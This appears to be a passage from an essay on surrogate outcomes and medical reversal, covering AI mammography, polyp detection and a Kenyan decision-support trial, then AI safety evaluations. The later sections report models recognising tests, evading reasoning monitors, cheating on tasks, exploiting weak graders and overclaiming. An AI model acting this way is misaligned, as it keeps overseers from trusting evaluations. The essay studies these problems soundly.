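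The investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. Their main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. These cancers tend to be aggressive, so counting them is closer to measuring what matters to patients than a laboratory score is. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators had decided beforehand to call the AI arrangement no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, and they narrowly did so.

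Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial. But the totals were 82 and 93, and chance could easily explain a difference of 11. The result for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, looks stronger at 80.5% against 73.8%. However, sensitivity depends on both the cancers that screening detects ($D$) and the interval cancers ($I$):

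$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{D}{D + I}$$

The published percentages imply that screening detected about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%, so about two thirds of the gain comes from detecting more cancers. Treating some of these extra cancers early will have helped, but others might never have caused harm. The next round of screening should give some indication of which is more common, because if the AI is finding dangerous cancers early, fewer of them should turn up later.

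MASAI is much better evidence than any for the older software. It showed that the AI arrangement cut radiologists' reading work by 44% without a large increase in missed cancers, which is a good reason to adopt it where radiologists are scarce. It is still unknown whether the arrangement also saves lives.

### Polyp detection

Most colorectal cancers develop from polyps, which doctors can remove during a colonoscopy before they turn into cancer. But doctors miss about a quarter of adenomas, a common type of precancerous polyp. Detection software analyses the colonoscope video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The surrogate outcome is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

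There is good evidence that patients of doctors with high detection rates get less cancer. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 doctors. Patients whose doctors were in the top fifth for detection were 48% less likely to develop cancer between examinations than patients whose doctors were in the bottom fifth, and each extra percentage point in a doctor's rate was associated with a 3% lower risk. Software also raises the detection rate, from 36.7% to 44.7% in a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials. If that eight-point increase reduced risk as much as an eight-point difference between doctors predicts, the risk of cancer would fall by about 22% ($1 - 0.97^8$).

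Extra adenomas found with software may matter much less for cancer prevention than those found by doctors with high detection rates. A doctor who finds many adenomas probably also looks harder for the dangerous ones and removes them more completely, whereas software can raise the rate by adding tiny polyps that would seldom have become cancer. We lack evidence of trial-level surrogacy, meaning that interventions which find more adenomas also prevent more cancer.

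Advanced adenomas are a better guide to cancer risk. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos, 2026) defines them as adenomas that measure at least 10 mm across or have certain abnormal features under the microscope. In the pooled trials, doctors found 0.16 of these per colonoscopy with software and 0.15 without. The detection rate for advanced lesions in the same analysis showed a relative improvement of 16%, so the evidence is mixed. The software's effect on cancer cases and deaths is unknown because the trials have mainly measured detection.

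*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a more recent trial of 1,356 people at four hospitals in Taiwan where doctors already had high detection rates. Doctors found adenomas in 58.5% of patients with the software and 53.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The extra adenomas were mostly 5 mm or smaller, and there was no clear increase in advanced ones. But under American guidelines, 10.4% of the software group would need another colonoscopy in three to five years, compared with 7.2% of the others, and it is uncertain whether these patients would benefit enough to justify the added burden.

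Doctors may also come to depend on the software. In a Polish study that Spadaccini and colleagues discuss, the detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.1% after AI came into use. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, trials that count polyps only while the software is on will not detect it.

Hsu and colleagues report that the American Gastroenterological Association neither recommends nor discourages routine use, because the long-term benefit is uncertain and removing low-risk polyps could strain resources. That position is reasonable given this evidence. However, European and American endoscopy societies treat the adenoma detection rate as a key measure of quality, which gives doctors a reason to use software that raises the rate, whether or not it prevents cancer.

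### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with about three years of medical training see patients. As a clinician fills in a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends the entries to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Red means the clinician must read a warning, for example about an unnecessary antibiotic, before continuing. If the tool catches mistakes before patients leave, they should get better treatment and recover sooner.

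*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI staff, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors read the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not significant.

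Ratings based on notes are a surrogate outcome, and the tool can improve the notes directly. A clinician who writes down more after a prompt will look more thorough even if the treatment stays the same. The measured reduction in treatment errors also depended on the rater, and was 22% when GPT-4.1 rated the notes.

The randomised trial followed in 2026. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed the results of 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of family doctors judged these cases without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

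| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio with AI Consult (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Correct use of antibiotics for fever | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Treatment failure | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospitalisation | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

The notes and plans clearly improved. Treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool (2.2% against 2.0%), but the odds ratio of 0.77, adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, suggests a benefit. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the control group's. If treatment fails more often at such a clinic for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw percentages will make the tool look worse than it is. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics.

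This result doesn't show that the tool helps or that it is useless, because the interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The investigators had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. An effect that large now looks unlikely, but a smaller one could still be worthwhile. The model cost about four cents per patient, so if the investigators' central estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, each failure prevented would cost about $8 in model fees. A rough calculation using the trial's assumptions suggests that detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 40,000 patients. Yet in Herrera-Perez and colleagues' count, a result like this for an established practice would have looked like a reversal.

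Better advice could fail to improve health at several points. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of cases. Many patients would also have recovered anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that when illnesses clear up on their own, even much better clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

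### Is adoption too fast or too slow?

In April 2026 Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto argued in *Nature Medicine* that medicine has adopted AI without learning enough about whether it helps patients. Most studies measure how accurate an algorithm is on old or carefully controlled data, and research funding may reward novelty more than clinical testing. According to *Viewpoint* in Becker's Hospital Review, Wiens and Goldenberg want more randomised trials, more attention to patient outcomes and continued monitoring once a tool is in use.

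A later count supports them. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the AI devices that American regulators had cleared by December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. That is very few, even though not every device needs such a trial (a program that only sharpens an image may not).

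In *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, a response to a similar call for evidence from the journal's editors, the cardiologist Eric Topol argues that hospitals neglect imaging tools that have done well in trials, while doctors and patients rush to use chatbots that have not. He cites a March 2026 survey of 1,700 American doctors in which 72% said they used generative AI for something and 35% used it in direct patient care. For diagnosis and treatment, he wants large prospective studies, ideally randomised, with independent assessment of health outcomes. So he largely agrees with Wiens and Goldenberg about chatbots.

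Topol's case for faster adoption is good for mammography, where MASAI measured interval cancers and found that AI greatly reduced the workload. It is weaker for colonoscopy. He counts the 44 trials as proof of a substantial advantage, but that advantage is in finding adenomas. He asks for evidence on health outcomes when the tool is a chatbot, and the same standard should apply to colonoscopy. He also cites an AI system that detected pancreatic cancer on scans a median of 475 days early. This could be very valuable, but patients benefit only if earlier treatment helps them live longer or better.

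Topol also points out that an AI model is often out of date by the time a trial's results appear, a problem drug trials seldom face. GPT-4o was an old model when the Kenyan trial came out, and a newer one might well do better. Topol replies that enthusiasts who say so should prove it. A better model would improve the advice, but clinicians might not follow it, and following it might not help patients.

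Knapp points to a more direct connection with medical reversal. AI reference tools, which answer doctors' questions, may recommend practices that trials have already reversed. This is plausible because a practice that doctors used for years has many papers recommending it and perhaps only one or two contradicting it. Researchers could check by asking these tools about the 396 practices on Herrera-Perez and colleagues' list and counting how many the tools still recommend.

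## Does the warning apply to AI safety measures?

The warning applies to many AI safety measures, which are training methods, procedures or rules meant to reduce harm from an AI system. Designers usually have a plausible account of why a measure should work, and they can check it quickly with safety evaluations, which test how a model behaves. But the outcome that matters is harm once people use the system. A safety evaluation score is a surrogate outcome, like the width of an artery on an X-ray, and a measure could improve the score without preventing any harm.

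Some researchers have drawn parts of this parallel. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares safety evaluations with drug trials and surrogate outcomes. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, uses methods from clinical trials, such as blinding, to study safety tests. The further claim that some safety measures now in use probably do nothing is an inference from medicine, unsupported by a count of reversals like Prasad and Cifu's.

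### What a clean test result proves

Suppose that testers send a model 520 requests for harmful material, the number in a popular benchmark called AdvBench, and the model never gives a harmful answer. Kaur calculates how much this should reassure them. The testers compare two hypotheses: that the model is risky and gives harmful answers at a rate $p_u$, or that it is acceptable and gives them at a lower rate $p_s$. After $n$ clean answers,

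$$\text{new odds that the model is risky} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

If a risky model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000, the risky model would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time and the acceptable one 77% of the time. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds that the model is risky by only 0.77. Testers who started with a 50% estimate that the model was risky would lower that estimate to 44%.

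Clean results are much better evidence about common harms. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean answers halve the odds, and 520 would bring a 50% chance down to 7%. As the harm becomes rarer, the required number of prompts rises in proportion:

| Harm rate of the risky model (the acceptable one has half) | Clean answers that halve the odds | Clean answers that cut the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
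| 1 in 100 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The eight sets of test questions that Kaur reviewed contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. A good safety measure might more than halve a risky model's rate of harmful answers. But even if the alternative to the risky model never gave a harmful answer, 520 clean answers would multiply the odds that the tested model is the risky one by 0.59, assuming a risky rate of 1 in 1,000.

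The evidence is usually weaker than these figures suggest. Benchmarks often contain many variants of one request, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. If the prompts come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Benchmark prompts may also differ from what users send. Kaur found that prompts in two benchmarks were about three times as similar to one another as to a sample of real queries. That sample came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, but a clean result gives no upper bound on the harm from requests unlike those in the test.

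Skilled attackers can provide more evidence than a long list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails once against a model, the odds that the model is risky fall ninefold. But the testers need to know both percentages. They can estimate the first by attacking a model that they know to be dangerous, which Kaur says laboratories rarely report doing. The second matters just as much, because attackers who succeed equally often against both kinds of model provide no evidence about which kind they are testing.

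Scores also depend on how testers ask the questions. Gringras found that switching the same questions between multiple choice and free answers moved the score by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the measurement, not a change in the models. In another experiment, he used software that split each task among several copies of a model. This made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better on the same questions. A developer can fairly compare scores before and after a safety measure if everything else stays the same, but any improvement may not carry over to a product that uses the model differently.

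### Models that recognise a test

A language model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas measuring an artery doesn't widen it. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) described more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, which look for behaviour that developers don't want. In some tests the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, which is one place researchers look for signs that a model has recognised a test.

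In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading over time. That may be right, but recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. In an informal experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with or without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1 cheated about as often with the line (53%) as without it (57%).

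This was one added line in one task, and peralice calls the work tentative. A second result is more worrying, because it suggests that a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have overestimated how much honesty had improved. Across the whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Yet Fable 5.2 seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

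If a training method makes a model behave well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will make the method look better established without revealing the problem. Attacking a model known to be dangerous doesn't solve this, because that model may not recognise a test that the new one recognises. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The most obvious remedy is to also measure behaviour in real use, where there is no test to recognise, though a model might still mistake real work for a test.

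### A direct test of plausible measures

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested some safety measures in an experiment much like a clinical trial. Earlier research had found that a team of AI agents working on a task sometimes acts less safely than a single agent using the same model. The paper tested two natural remedies, having the agents review one another's work and giving them a group chat, along with several others.

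In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Catching 95% of the cases among the 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 were discharged at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Their safety score was the share of sepsis cases their program caught.

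Each team had eight programmers and a manager that divided the work into eight parts. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. Since they controlled the arrangement and repeated the task, they could attribute large differences to the arrangement, as in a randomised trial. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the ordinary team's safety score was about 59 percentage points below a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but 5 or less with the two weaker models.

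| Measure added to the team | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents or the manager review the work, with or without a focus on safety | Did not close the gap |
| Every programmer is responsible for safety, or must report concerns to the manager | Did not close the gap |
| Group chat | Some improvement with two models |
| The manager writes a safety document for the team | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
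| One programmer is the safety lead, with authority to change any part | Effective with three of the five models |
| Safety document and safety lead together | The only reliable measure |

The document and lead together raised the safety score by an average of 32 points across the models compared with the ordinary team, and the lead alone raised it by an average of 26.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, or to fix it when they saw that it missed patients. Adjusting for these behaviours shrank the single agent's advantage from 24 points to 4. This is reasonable evidence for the explanation, but not as strong as the evidence that the safety lead worked. Another Claude model judged the agents' behaviour from the transcripts, and it already knew each program's final score.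 It was told to quote evidence for every judgement, but knowing the score could still have influenced it.

The combination also did best on a second programming task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, although the Opus 4.6 team was still 8 points less safe than a single agent. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well on this task. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on the news task, at 3 points, so a developer who had tested it only on news would have had little idea how it would do on sepsis. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's ethics score.

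So several sensible measures failed, and a company that already relied on agents reviewing one another would have had something close to a reversal. But the study covers only Claude models on invented assignments, and its safety scores are themselves surrogates for harm. It was also designed so that more safety meant giving up more in return. A measure can raise the score just by making agents more cautious, as a program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis. Srinivasan and colleagues think the safety document works partly this way. Whether that is an improvement depends on what is given up for the extra caution.

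### What randomised studies can measure

Many harms depend on how people respond to AI, so studying them requires human participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers studies that randomly assign people to work with or without access to an AI system, then compare their performance, behaviour or wellbeing. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult used a similar design, though it randomised clinicians and measured patients' health. Trials of this kind can test whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task. They could also compare versions of a product with and without a safeguard.

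According to the guidelines, people in the control group may use AI anyway, and a developer may update the model during the study. Researchers can reduce these problems by monitoring participants' AI use and keeping the model version the same throughout. Even then, the result applies to a particular model, task and group of people.

Better tests without people can do only part of this work. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a trial of chatbots for medical advice. Models identified the patient's condition 95% of the time from complete descriptions by doctors, but only 34% of the time when members of the public used them. Raman and colleagues attributed 12 points of the drop to descriptions in patients' own words and another 19 to back-and-forth conversation. A better benchmark could include both.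 The remaining 30 points appeared only with real users making their own decisions. This single trial measured usefulness, not safety, but a safeguard that depends on users heeding a warning could fail for the same reason.

One objection is that models change faster than trials finish. This is often true of studies of people. It is less of a problem when researchers can test a measure on the agents themselves, because they can repeat the experiment with each new model, and the uneven results for Mythos Preview suggest that they should.

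A harder problem is that researchers can't run a trial with catastrophe as the outcome, because causing one would be indefensible and waiting for one would defeat the purpose. Without data on the real outcome, they also can't estimate trial-level surrogacy, so Schultzberg's decision rule for product changes can't be used here. They can test whether a measure reduces smaller failures, such as agents ignoring a danger they have noticed, but they then need a mechanism to connect those failures to a catastrophe. A negative result is more informative than a positive one, because a measure that can't stop agents from ignoring a small danger is unlikely to stop them from ignoring a large one. Success on small failures may not carry over to large ones.

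### Are safety measures like parachutes?

Some precautions seem too obvious to test. In 2003 Gordon Smith and Jill Pell published a satirical review in the *BMJ*, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*. They found no randomised trials of parachutes and suggested that the keenest believers in randomised trials should volunteer for one. Doctors have cited it ever since to defend treatments that lack a trial.

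Prasad and three colleagues replied in *Most medical practices are not parachutes* (2018), where they identified 35 medical practices that authors had compared to parachutes. Researchers had started or completed randomised trials of most of them, and only a minority of those trials had shown a clear benefit. Parachutes are exceptional because almost everyone who falls from a plane without one dies and most people with one survive, an effect too large for chance or differences between jumpers to explain.

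A second joke was a real randomised trial, reported by Robert Yeh and colleagues in 2018, in which parachutes did not reduce deaths or major injuries among people jumping from an aircraft parked on the ground. If people refuse to join a trial when the danger is serious, the trial may include only those who hardly need the protection, and its negative result will not apply to anyone else. A safety measure for highly capable AI could likewise look useless in tests on models too weak to do much harm.

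A few AI safety measures resemble parachutes. An agent with no password for a hospital's records and no other way in cannot alter them, and a company doesn't need a trial to know that. The argument is much weaker for training a model to be honest or having agents check one another's work. These measures depend on how a model behaves in situations that nobody has tested, and their effects may be small. Before the experiment, safety reviews by other agents would have seemed as obvious a precaution as a safety lead.

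### Should restraint need less proof than deployment?

Governments face the same question when they regulate AI. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should rest on a scientific understanding of AI's risks, which was still limited. They wanted more research and transparency, and a plan that set out in advance how policy would respond to possible findings. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell answered in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments neglect some risks when they set the standard of evidence too high. They pointed out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

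Both groups want governments to help produce evidence, and they differ mainly on what to do in the meantime. Casper and colleagues would begin with rules that make risks easier to find and study, such as requirements to document and report them. This makes sense for those rules, because it would be circular to demand strong evidence of a risk before requiring companies to disclose the information that could reveal it. But it does not settle how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what companies can build or sell.

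Kaur's calculation gives one way to set the standard for deployment. The worse it would be to release an unsafe model, compared with delaying a safe one, the more evidence a regulator should demand. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad and the regulator starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, the evidence must cut those odds 100-fold. By the table above, this takes 915 clean answers when the risky rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000.

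The same reasoning usually sets a lower standard for a precaution. Suppose that a precaution costs $K$ and a catastrophe would cost $H$. Let $q$ be the chance that the precaution prevents a catastrophe, and $s$ the chance that it causes one, for example by making people careless. It is worth adopting if

$$(q - s) \times H > K$$

If a catastrophe would cause 1,000 times as much loss as a precaution, the precaution is worthwhile even if it lowers the net risk by just over 0.1 percentage points. No feasible trial could detect such a small change in the risk of such a rare event, so waiting for one would mean rejecting worthwhile precautions along with useless ones.

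But $s$ also matters more when a catastrophe would be worse. Encainide and flecainide were precautions too, and they killed patients in a way that the argument for them had left out. A safety measure could similarly cause harm if it leads a company to release a model that it would otherwise have held back. In the example above, a measure that prevents a catastrophe with a probability of 0.2% but causes one with a probability of 0.3% is worse than nothing, even if it is free.

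The evidence a safety measure needs should therefore depend on what people do because of it. If a company would release a model anyway, a plausible mechanism is nearly enough to justify adding a cheap monitor, provided someone tests the monitor afterwards. But if the company is releasing the model because of the monitor, the evidence for the monitor should be as strong as the evidence required for the release.
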